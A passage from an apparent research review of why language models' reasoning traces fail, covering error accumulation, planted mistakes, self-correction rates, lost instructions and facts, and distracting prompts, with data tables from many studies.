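Each model's chance of success fell roughly exponentially toward a minimum level as the number of items *n* grew, with the part above that minimum proportional to e^(−*n*/*ν*). A larger *ν* means a slower decline. On addition, *ν* was 26 for the 1.5B model and 364 for the 70B model. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied *ν* by about 1.6.

This curve has the same form as *p*ⁿ. If accuracy starts at 100% and falls towards zero, these values correspond to an error rate of about 3.7% per number for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest. With 50 numbers to add, the smallest model would succeed 15% of the time and the largest 87%. This suggests that weaker models lose accuracy faster with each additional step.

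But *n* is the size of the problem, not the length of the trace. Some of the decline also had other causes. Laber and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model did not finish its trace within 75,000 tokens, and the smaller models often gave no answer on long strings of brackets.

The larger models did not generally use fewer tokens. On the task of finding an item in a list, doubling the list's length made correct answers about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long, whatever the model's size. The prediction that stronger models need fewer steps may still hold, because the models may not have written traces of their optimal length. All five learned from the same teacher's traces, and the team notes that current training often rewards correct answers without rewarding short ones.

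The comparison also covers only correct answers, so it leaves out the long traces in which the small models failed. Those traces may account for most of the difference in length.

### Long chains of easy steps

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* seems at first to be evidence against error accumulation. In its simplest problems, a model reads up to 128 rules of the form "if A then B", written with random names, and must determine whether the last item in the chain is true. With 128 rules, 14 of the 16 models answered at least 95% of the problems correctly. Most of these models had 12 billion parameters or fewer.

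The steps may have been too easy for errors to build up. The lowest score, 70%, came from the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. If its mistakes were independent, it must have got about 99.7% of its steps right. Chains of harder steps could fail much sooner.

The benchmark is also a weak test of whether models can follow 128 steps. The correct answer to all these problems was "True", so a model that always answered "True" would have scored 100%. All seven instruction-tuned models scored 100%, but they could output at most 128 tokens, far too few to write out the whole chain.

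The score at each length comes from at most 20 trials, and even a perfect 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84%. The benchmark excludes trials that ran into a token limit. One version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus has a perfect score at 128 steps that comes from only three trials.

The models did much worse when the premises contradicted each other. These chains had only five steps, but another premise stated that an item along the way was false. The benchmark counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The instruction-tuned models usually answered "True" and scored 0% to 0.3%, while the reasoning models scored 7.5% to 72.5%.

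The 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 did worst on the long chains but tied for the highest score on these contradictions. The contradictions involve only short chains, so length can't explain the low scores on them. The prompt also lacked an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, so some models may have detected the contradiction and still chosen another answer.

### Broad tasks and deep tasks

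In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found much larger losses on long chains of reasoning. They created more than 23 million statements in formal logic, each with a proof that it is true or false. They fine-tuned one set of models to write the proof before answering and another to answer directly. They trained the models on problems with proofs of median length or shorter and tested them on problems with longer proofs.

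The team compared tasks by depth, meaning the number of steps in a proof, and breadth, meaning the number of different statements of a given size. In the title, the round loaf stands for broad, shallow tasks and the baguette for narrow, deep ones. One of the broad tasks allowed any statement in propositional logic. The deepest task concerned the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A step-by-step proof of this simple-sounding principle can become extremely long.

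Models that wrote proofs usually did better on broad tasks, especially the larger models, but models that answered directly did better on narrow or deep tasks. The gap reached 50 points on the pigeonhole problems at 7 billion parameters. The same pattern appeared in the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

Error accumulation probably isn't the main reason for this loss. The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer ordinary mistakes than the other models when they gave an answer, but they often failed to finish on deep problems. Their training included only proofs up to the median length, so the test also required them to write longer proofs than they had practised, which models that answered directly didn't have to do.

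The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, suggests that long traces dilute the information needed to reach the right answer. This explanation comes from a much simpler experiment, in which a single-layer network had to decide whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. To learn a chain twice as long, the network had to be twice as wide without a trace, but four times as wide with a trace that listed the symbols in the chain, because the trace spread the useful signal over more tokens.

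With a trace, however, the network stayed accurate as the number of separate chains grew, while direct answers became less accurate at longer distances. The traces made new problems look more like those in training, and the direct model tended to learn shortcuts that stopped working.

Tong and colleagues do not claim that dilution explains the language models' failures, and their error counts are stronger evidence for unfinished proofs. The models learned from fixed formal proofs, without reinforcement learning that might have taught them to finish or to find a shorter route. The 50-point loss therefore shows how badly models trained to copy proofs can do on longer problems, but reasoning models that have learned to adjust their own traces may do better.

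## Mistakes that stay in the trace and correct answers that are abandoned

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that mistakes are independent, but a wrong line stays in the trace and can affect later lines. The model may correct the mistake, or it may carry the wrong number through to the end. Rechecking can also lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Errors planted in short solutions

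To find out what models do with a wrong line, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems and asked them to finish. Each model saw a correct version and an altered version of the same text. In one test, the researchers replaced the result of a calculation with a wrong number. In another, they kept the correct solution but scattered irrelevant remarks through it. Each test used 100 randomly chosen problems. These are some of the results, in percent of problems solved:

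| Model | Arithmetic test: correct text | With an error | Padding test: correct text | With padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 | 99 | 93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 | 95 | 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 | 89 | 89 |
| Ministral 8B | 98 | 69 | 96 | 99 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Large (675B) | 97 | 89 | 98 | 97 |

A single wrong number lowered the scores of the two smallest models by 56 and 58 points. The 8-billion-parameter models lost 29 and 35 points, and the four open models with more than 100 billion parameters lost between 3 and 8.

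In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half the total. The altered text gave 42 + 14 as 54, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In a different problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled a planted error as a typo, recalculated the number and got the right answer, but that error was easier to spot because the text gave 40 − 7 as 89.

Padding had little effect, with Ministral 3B losing 6 points and no other model losing more than 4. This suggests that wrong content does more damage than extra text, but the padding test was easy because the correct solution stayed in the text, and in a published example it even included the final answer. The result is therefore little evidence of how thousands of tokens of unnecessary reasoning would affect a model.

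Removing steps hurt small models more than larger ones. The researchers cut some solutions short and added "Therefore, the answer is:" to prompt an immediate answer. Ministral 3B lost 15 points and Ministral 8B lost 10, while most of the larger models lost nothing. On these problems, Ministral 3B did worse with too little reasoning than with some unnecessary text.

### Reasoning models that resume their own traces

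von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reached a more favourable result. They tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. They interrupted each model's own correct trace at one of five points and changed it, for example by adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from there eight times.

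Most models still answered correctly in a majority of the eight attempts on nearly every problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 recovered least well. The team also added up to five wrong steps to traces on the logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. These are the shares of correct answers, in percent:

| Model | One wrong step | Five wrong steps |
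|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 94.2 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama 8B | 95.0 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 98.9 | 94.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.1 |

The 63.4% doesn't measure how much harm one wrong step did, because the 1.5B model may have solved some of these problems by luck the first time and would fail some of those on a second attempt anyway. Its further fall of almost 18 points is better evidence that errors in the trace hurt it more than they hurt the larger models.

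Training probably explains much of the contrast with *Fragile Thoughts*. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points when given one wrong number, while the distilled Llama model of the same size still answered 95% of the logic problems correctly after a wrong step. Reasoning models also write long traces with many chances to recheck, whereas the GSM8K solutions had only 3 to 10 steps. Aravindan and Kejriwal's models may also have treated the text as correct because it came with the question. Apart from the 1.5B model, the reasoning models all had at least 7 billion parameters, so the studies agree that the smallest models are the most vulnerable.

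Some of the wrong steps may also have been harmless. Another model wrote them, and the published example is correct. The problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is put in front of it. The supposedly wrong step sets 500 plus the number equal to 12 less than nine times the number, which is the right equation.

A strong model can often solve a problem by continuing a weak model's disturbed trace, but a weak model does only slightly better with a strong model's trace than with its own. When QwQ-32B took over disturbed traces from the 1.5B model, it solved 97.1% of the problems in a majority of attempts. The 1.5B model solved 67.1% when it continued QwQ's traces and 65.3% when it continued its own. All these traces came from correct solutions, so the swap doesn't show how much the weak model's own bad start would hurt it.

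### Doubt that helps a model recover

von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models usually reacted to a disturbance by expressing doubt, for example with "Wait, no, that's not quite right". In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose right after a disturbance and returned to normal within about five sentences.

When another model reworded the trace so far in a more assertive style, the share fell to about 8%. This rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including wrong steps. It lost some content in 2% to 8% of the traces checked, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Still, reflection seems to help these models, even though small models can also copy it merely as a style.

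A model can express doubt without finding its mistake. When the team inserted "Wait" after a wrong step, the share of logic problems solved rose by less than one percentage point on average. In a separate test, models had to identify the first wrong step in a finished solution. The 1.5B model found it in 55% of arithmetic solutions and 12% of word-sorting solutions, while QwQ-32B found it in 90% and 53%.

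Mistakes can also make traces longer. After a wrong step, the 1.5B model's traces grew by 32%, while those of the 7B to 32B distilled Qwen models grew by 9% to 14%. A weak model may therefore write a long trace because it has trouble recovering from an error.

### Errors that make new errors more likely

An error in the text can also affect steps that don't depend on it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. A model had a list of 100 common words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, it received one word, looked up its number, added that number to a running total and reported the new total. A turn counted as correct if the total changed by the right amount, so an old mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

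The team tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with thinking turned off. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation continued, which contradicts the assumption of a constant *p*.

This decline could have come from the growing length of the text alone. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the invented answers were correct, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Accuracy fell at every model size as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

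The effect grew with model size, perhaps because larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern their context contains, including a pattern of mistakes. Small models also had less accuracy to lose, since they made more mistakes at turn 100 even when their history was correct.

The effect disappeared in thinking mode, where the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. The software also deleted each trace before the next turn, and the models' new traces did not refer to earlier answers.

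Ordinary chain of thought did not have this benefit. The Gemma 3 models wrote out their steps but still made more mistakes when their history contained errors. Their earlier traces remained in the context, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of deleting old text. Deletion alone does help, since a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model stayed accurate for longer when its context contained only the most recent turns.

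This limits how far the result applies to a single long trace, because wrong lines stay in the trace while the model is writing it. Sinha and colleagues also asked models to check their previous total at each turn. The Gemma models improved at first, but the checks filled their context sooner and accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

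*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines a related effect, the influence of a model's earlier answers on its later ones when nobody asks it to be consistent. It traces this influence to particular attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current calculation. Ten heads accounted for all of the influence in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but for 28% to 40% of it in models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. The influence seems to be spread across more heads in large models, which fits the finding that size alone doesn't remove it.

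### What a recheck can gain and lose

Suppose that each recheck turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability *a* and a wrong answer into a right one with probability *b*. If *A* is the model's accuracy before a recheck, its accuracy afterwards is

*A*′ = (1 − *a*) × *A* + *b* × (1 − *A*)

The first product covers right answers that survive, and the second covers wrong answers that the model repairs. Accuracy stops changing when the model loses as many right answers as it gains, which happens at *b*/(*a* + *b*). After *t* rechecks, starting from an accuracy of *A*₀, it is

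*A*ₜ = *b*/(*a* + *b*) + (1 − *a* − *b*)ᵗ × (*A*₀ − *b*/(*a* + *b*))

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same relation to explain why accuracy levels off over several rounds of correction. The numbers below are invented to illustrate it, and accuracies are in percent:

| *a* | *b* | Starting accuracy | After five rechecks | Eventual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
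| 0.10 | 0.05 | 45 | 38.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 20 | 27.4 | 33.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 70 | 76.3 | 83.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 90 | 86.9 | 83.3 |

Rechecking helps only when a model starts below the accuracy that repeated rechecking would eventually produce. A model that is bad at checking can still gain if most of its first answers are wrong, because it has few right answers to lose. Even a model that is good at checking can lose accuracy on easy questions, where almost every change is for the worse. Whether rechecking hurts therefore depends on how often the model corrects wrong answers and how often it abandons right ones, as well as on its initial accuracy.

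Constant rates are a simplification. Under this formula, accuracy moves steadily towards its final level (as long as *a* + *b* is below 1), so it can't rise and then fall. But when Ghosal and colleagues forced their distilled models to continue, accuracy rose and then fell, which suggests that rechecks became less reliable as the traces grew. The rates also differ between problems. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) tracked how often models solved individual AIME 2025 problems over several rounds of reflection. The solve rate rose greatly for some problems, but stayed the same or fell for others.

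### Revisions in models of different sizes

In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when reasoning models revise their answers many times. For 90 AIME problems, they removed the final answer from each solution and added "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model gave the higher probability. They repeated this 40 times.

We can use the formula to infer what the early changes in accuracy imply about *a* and *b*. The starting accuracies below are approximate and come from the same team's tests on these problems. The last column shows how often a revision left a wrong answer unchanged:

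| Model | Starting accuracy (%) | Accuracy with revisions | Implied rates | Wrong answer kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 24 | fell | *a* more than 3.2 times *b* | 58 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 42 | fell | *a* more than 1.4 times *b* | 32 |
| LIMO | 57 | rose, then fluctuated | *b* more than 1.3 times *a* | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 59 | rose, then fluctuated | *b* more than 1.4 times *a* | 70 |
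| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 60 | rose, then fluctuated | *b* more than 1.5 times *a* | 72 |

The 1.5B model had about three wrong answers for every right one, so its accuracy could fall only if it abandoned right answers at more than about three times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones. This supports the idea that, among the distilled Qwen models, weaker models are worse at revision.

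Size isn't the whole explanation, since QwQ-32B-Preview has as many parameters as the largest distilled model and also lost accuracy. It kept a wrong answer in only 32% of cases but rarely replaced it with the right one, so changing its answers did little good without the ability to recognise better ones.

Zeng and colleagues report that the share of answers that went from wrong to right stayed below 10% for every model, and that the better models' gains levelled off after about ten revisions. Most of these gains came from solutions that were initially short. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) likewise found that models may switch back and forth between solutions when researchers keep adding "Wait".

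The 1.5B model did much better when it started over. Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 separate solutions and took the most common answer, which raised the model's accuracy from 24% to 40%. The model could therefore find more right answers than its revisions suggest. A new solution doesn't have the earlier mistakes in its context.

The team also compared solutions of different lengths without forcing any revisions. They sampled five solutions per question. Among questions with both right and wrong solutions, the right ones were shorter on average for every model. The gap was much larger for the 1.5B model and QwQ-32B-Preview than for the full DeepSeek-R1. Longer solutions contained more instances of "wait". Question difficulty can't explain the gap, because the comparison uses the same questions, but early mistakes could still make a solution both longer and wrong.

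*First Try Matters* (2025) found that the text after a model's first proposed answer rarely changes that answer. Training on examples with more of this reflection made models' first answers more accurate but did not make the models better at correcting mistakes. The first answers apparently improved because the examples showed the models more ways to reason about a problem.

### Right answers lost before the end

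A model can also lose a right answer before it has formally proposed one. The forced answers that Caldarella and colleagues collected along each trace show how often this happens. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 first gave the right answer after about 30 pieces on average, less than a tenth of the average full trace. These are the shares of questions on which each model gave a correct forced answer at some point, and on which it still had the right answer at the end:

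| Model | Test | Right at some point (%) | Right at the end (%) | Lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 77.9 | 55.8 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 91.7 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| Intern-S1 | GPQA | 84.7 | 64.4 | 20.3 |
| Intern-S1 | AIME 2025 | 72.2 | 38.9 | 33.3 |

Qwen3 lost the right answer on more than a third of the AIME questions where it had given one. These losses are much more frequent than the changes reported in *First Try Matters*, probably because forced answers include lucky guesses that the model would never have proposed on its own, especially on the four-option GPQA questions.

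The loss rates are also not the same as *a*, since they cover a whole trace rather than one recheck. The study shows that right answers can be unstable, but it doesn't compare models of different sizes, so it doesn't show that right answers are less stable in weaker models.

Caldarella and colleagues examined how image-reading models lost right answers. They compared the last correct point in each trace with its end, and an AI judge sorted 4,842 traces that had lost a right answer by type of error. Most losses came from faulty logic or misreading the image. Calculation mistakes were not the most common type for any model on any test. In one example, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then wrongly described part of the picture and changed its answer to five.

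A model that reinterprets the question can calculate every later step correctly and still get the wrong answer, so checking its arithmetic would not reveal the problem. This differs from the planted arithmetic errors in *Fragile Thoughts*, where the model only had to redo one sum.

Stopping earlier made these losses more common. When the researchers ended each trace once the answer had stayed the same for five pieces, the share of questions where a model lost a right answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. With a limit of two pieces, it was 14.1%. The researchers suggest that some models leave the right answer only temporarily, and that stopping early can cut them off before they return to it.

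## How facts and instructions in the question get lost

A model can calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer because it stops using a fact or instruction from the question, or uses it wrongly, even though the question is still in its context.

### How a model looks back at the question

A language model draws on earlier text through attention. In each layer, its attention heads compare the current position with every token so far and give each token a score for how relevant it seems. They turn the scores into weights that add up to 1 and mix the information from the tokens in those proportions. If token *j* has the score *s*ⱼ and there are *n* tokens, its weight is

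exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

Every token in the trace adds a term to the softmax denominator, so a longer trace leaves less attention weight for the question unless the scores change. Suppose an instruction consists of ten tokens with a score of 3, and all other tokens have a score of 0. The instruction gets 67% of the weight when there are 100 other tokens, but only 4% when there are 5,000. Raising its tokens' scores to 6.9 would bring it back to about 67%, so a model that has learned to score important tokens highly enough can keep using them in a long trace.

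A long trace might make a model lose track of the question in two other ways. Models often restate a question in their own words, and if the paraphrase leaves out a detail, later steps may rely on the paraphrase and miss that detail. A longer trace also puts more text between the question and the current step, which could matter if a model favours recent text. Researchers have measured attention to the question directly, though mainly in very small models. The evidence on paraphrases and distance is indirect.

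### Attention to instructions

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested whether reasoning helps models follow instructions. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who compared long traces with short solutions.) They asked models either to answer directly or to think step by step about the instructions first. One of their two tests was IFEval, whose 541 prompts each contain one to three instructions that software can check. The other was ComplexBench, which combines instructions that depend on each other. These are some of the scores, in percent of instructions followed:

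| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, steps first | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, steps first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.4 | 61.9 | 50.0 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |

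The number of points a model lost was only loosely related to how weak it was. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B lost 16 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less than half a point, but these two models are extremes. The Llama models with 1 and 70 billion parameters both lost 8.3 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7. On ComplexBench, Llama 3 8B lost less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The link with weakness is clearer when the loss is measured as a share of the instructions each model had followed. On IFEval, this share was 17% for the 1B Llama model and 10% for the 70B one.

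Li and colleagues read the answers that reasoning had changed. Reasoning often helped models follow formats and unusual rules about wording. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to end a letter with a particular phrase and nothing after it. It added a full stop when it answered directly, but not after reasoning about the rule. In other cases, reasoning led models to plan the content and neglect simple rules, or to add helpful explanations that broke the rules.

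One prompt asked for a hotel advertisement without commas and told the model to repeat the request first. Claude mentioned the ban on commas twice in its reasoning, but its answer still contained a comma because it copied a sentence from the request that had one. So the model remembered the rule while reasoning but failed to apply it to the text it was copying.

Another published failure may be a scoring error. The prompt asked for an Italian haiku with no commas and at least four uses of the letter n. Claude's haiku followed all the rules, but the example counts as a failure because its reasoning trace contained commas. Li and colleagues say they scored only the answers. If the software often checked the traces too, the reported losses are too large.

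To test whether models attended less to their instructions after reasoning, the team had GPT-4o mark the parts of each prompt that stated a rule. For each layer, they then calculated

*β* = 1/(|*A*| × |*C*|) × the sum of *a*ⱼ(*t*) over all *t* in *A* and *j* in *C*

Here *C* is the set of tokens that state the rules, *A* is the set of tokens in the answer, and *a*ⱼ(*t*) is the attention weight from answer token *t* to rule token *j*, averaged over the layer's attention heads. The drop in attention is *β* for the direct answer minus *β* for the answer written after a reasoning trace.

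Attention to the rules usually dropped when the model wrote a reasoning trace before answering. The average drop was larger when reasoning had made the answer worse than when it had improved it, especially in the early and middle layers. The published results cover only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, so they don't show whether stronger models keep more of their attention on the rules.

Some drop in *β* is expected even in a model that follows instructions well, because the trace adds tokens that share the same total attention weight. The measure also counts only the rules in the original prompt, so if a model copies a rule into its trace and attends to the copy, *β* falls even though the model is still using the rule. The difference between better and worse answers is therefore more informative than the drop itself, but it is still a correlation.

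Li and colleagues found almost no relationship between trace length and the effect of reasoning on IFEval scores. Across 13 models, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.15. The two most negative values came from distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but even for these models length accounted for only about 3% of the variation. This is evidence against the idea that a growing trace gradually pushes the rules out of attention, because longer traces should then do more harm.

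### Instructions in long mathematical traces

Trace length seems to matter more for reasoning models that solve maths problems. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added one to three instructions about the answer, such as its language or punctuation, to each of 420 problems from GSM8K to AIME. None of the 23 reasoning models followed the instructions reliably. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed all of them on 50.7% of the problems.

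Among the distilled Qwen versions of DeepSeek-R1, this share rose from 17% at 1.5 billion parameters to 43% at 32 billion. But Qwen3-4B, at 44%, did slightly better than the distilled 70B Llama model, so training also matters. The instructions also lowered the share of correct math solutions, from 53% to 32% for the 1.5B distilled model and from 71% to 58% for the 32B version.

Fu and colleagues found that models followed fewer instructions as their reasoning traces grew longer. Difficulty could explain part of this, since the models also followed fewer instructions on hard problems. Limiting the length of the trace is a better test of the effect of length, and it led the models to follow more instructions but solve fewer problems correctly. Fu and colleagues suggest that a longer trace puts more distance between the instruction and the answer. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of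 distance from that of the amount of competing text, because a longer trace increases both.

Models are even worse at following instructions about the reasoning trace itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) gave models instructions on features such as the trace's language, format or length, and even the best open model tested followed them in fewer than 25% of its traces. A model can use the wrong language from the first sentence of its trace, when the instruction is still close by, so distance can't explain these failures. A lack of training on such instructions seems a likelier cause.

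### Facts in medical records

Medical records are a hard test of whether models keep track of details, because they are long and full of abbreviations, numbers and old diagnoses. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models with about 1 to 671 billion parameters on 87 tasks in nine languages. (Ghoshal and colleagues cite this study for the figure of 86.3%.) The tasks included diagnosing diseases, extracting information and answering questions about real patient records and consultations. The study compared a prompt that asked for only the answer with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning first.

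Step-by-step prompting lowered the average scores of 82 of the 95 models, and the other 13 gained at most 2.2 points. Even the strongest models lost a little. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 1.6 points, DeepSeek-R1 by 2.1 and GPT-4o by 3.5. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason without being prompted to, so the prompt may only have added a redundant explanation, as with the GPT-5 models on code.

The team sorted the models into five groups by their scores on direct answers. The average loss rose almost linearly from 5.8% of the score in the strongest group to 9.9% in the weakest, but individual models varied widely. BioMistral-7B, a medical model, lost 47% of its score and accounts for about a quarter of the weakest group's average loss. Qwen3-0.6B with thinking off gained 1.4 points, while Qwen3-32B lost more than 6 points whether thinking was on or off.

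The published scores imply that the strongest group of models lost about 2.4 points on average and the weakest group about 1.7. The weak models lost a larger share of their scores mainly because their scores were lower to begin with.

Wu and colleagues also sorted each model's answers on each task into ten groups by trace length. They compared each group's score with the model's direct answers to the same questions, which controls for much of the difference in difficulty between groups. As traces got longer, the relative loss grew from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o and from about 5% to 22% for the medical model Me-LLaMA-70B. All four models in this analysis were large, with at least 70 billion parameters where the size is known, so the analysis doesn't show how length affects small models.

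To check whether traces included the patient's details, the team used software to list the medical concepts in each record and each trace. Coverage is the share of the record's concepts that also appear in the trace. Reasoning hurt models' performance less when coverage was high. Covering more facts usually takes more words, so the extra length may do less harm than the content.

The study's guide to identifying errors gives an example of a paraphrase that loses facts. According to the record, a patient received 1 gram of the antibiotic ceftriaxone every 24 hours, but the model writes only that the patient received an antibiotic. This is true but omits the drug, the dose and the timing. If the next step is to check whether the dose was adequate, the model has to go back to the record. If it relies on its own summary instead, it may guess the dose.

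A paraphrase can also change a fact. A clinician who reviewed some of the traces found that models treated past conditions as current ones. Suppose a record mentions pneumonia two years ago, and an early step lists pneumonia among the patient's problems. The model can then reason correctly from that list and still attribute today's cough to the wrong illness.

OpenAI's o3 judged how often such errors occurred in three tasks, two on diagnosis and one on predicting deaths. It checked each trace for three kinds of error, and the results are in percent of traces:

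| Kind of error | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Me-LLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or false claims | 7.7 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| Missing facts | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 87.8 |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 96.8 |

The three general models rarely left out important facts. They more often added claims that were unsupported by the record or medically false, errors that can also result from missing medical knowledge. Only Me-LLaMA regularly omitted facts, and nearly all of its traces were also incomplete. Wu and colleagues attribute this to its training, which focused on medical questions and answers rather than patient records. The clinician agreed with about 97% or more of the errors that o3 flagged, but this check doesn't measure how many o3 missed.

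### Distractors and strong models

Strong models can also lose track of a simple question when they reason for longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to elicit this failure in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, gives as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. A second version uses irrelevant Python code instead of the statements.

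In another task, the model must predict students' grades from facts about their lives, such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time is by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the actual grades. In the last main task, the model must solve logic puzzles by working out from a list of clues who has which property, such as which position the designer occupies.

The team tested nine reasoning models from 2025. They were three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three from OpenAI (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3), and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. In one set-up, the researchers asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they let each model answer every question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. These were the main changes as reasoning got longer:

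| Task | When asked to reason more | In naturally longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with irrelevant maths | Claude models got worse; o4-mini, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved | Claude models, o4-mini and all open models got worse |
| Counting with irrelevant code | Claude models got worse; OpenAI models improved | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse; most others changed little |
| Predicting grades without examples | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 got worse; Qwen3-32B improved | Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse; others mostly showed no clear trend |
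| Logic puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini improved; others showed no clear trend | All nine models got worse |

On the counting task with irrelevant maths, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest. In their reasoning traces, models tried to use everything in the prompt. They often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors.

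OpenAI's models resisted the distractors better but were more easily misled by familiar wording. One question imitated the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle. It gave a 50.7% chance that at least two of the *n* people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often recognised the puzzle and applied its complicated solution. o3 did better when the prompt also contained irrelevant statements, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

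On the grades task, longer reasoning led Opus 4 to rely less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades less well. When the prompt included the details and grades of 8 or 16 other students, most models no longer got worse with longer reasoning. The models could evidently use long traces when the prompt gave them enough guidance, in this case concrete examples to compare with.

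Length alone probably doesn't explain the errors on the logic puzzles. The Claude models solved more puzzles when the researchers asked them to reason more, but when the models chose how long to reason, their longer answers were less accurate. Gema and colleagues found that the models worked through the clues systematically in their shortest answers, while in their longest they often tested one possibility after another and questioned earlier deductions.

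Longer reasoning had little effect on how well Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 did on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K and a version of it with irrelevant facts. The models' reasoning traces stayed under 1,000 tokens, so the result doesn't rule out losses at greater lengths. Irrelevant remarks about philosophy, psychology or AI alignment lowered accuracy on the fruit question by at most about 2 points. Distractors seem to do the most harm when they look like something the model should calculate or run.

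The study shows that stronger models also lose focus, but not whether weaker models are more prone to it, because it included no open model with fewer than 32 billion parameters. The team suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable, since DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the irrelevant maths than the two 32B models. But the team ran a version of R1 compressed to 4 bits per parameter and ran the Qwen3 models uncompressed, so compression may have contributed to the difference.

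### Earlier problems in the same context

A different test in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) suggests that newer frontier models handle irrelevant text better. The team gave models several unrelated AIME problems in one prompt, told them to solve them all, and scored only the last. By the time a model reached that problem, its context contained the long reasoning traces for the others.

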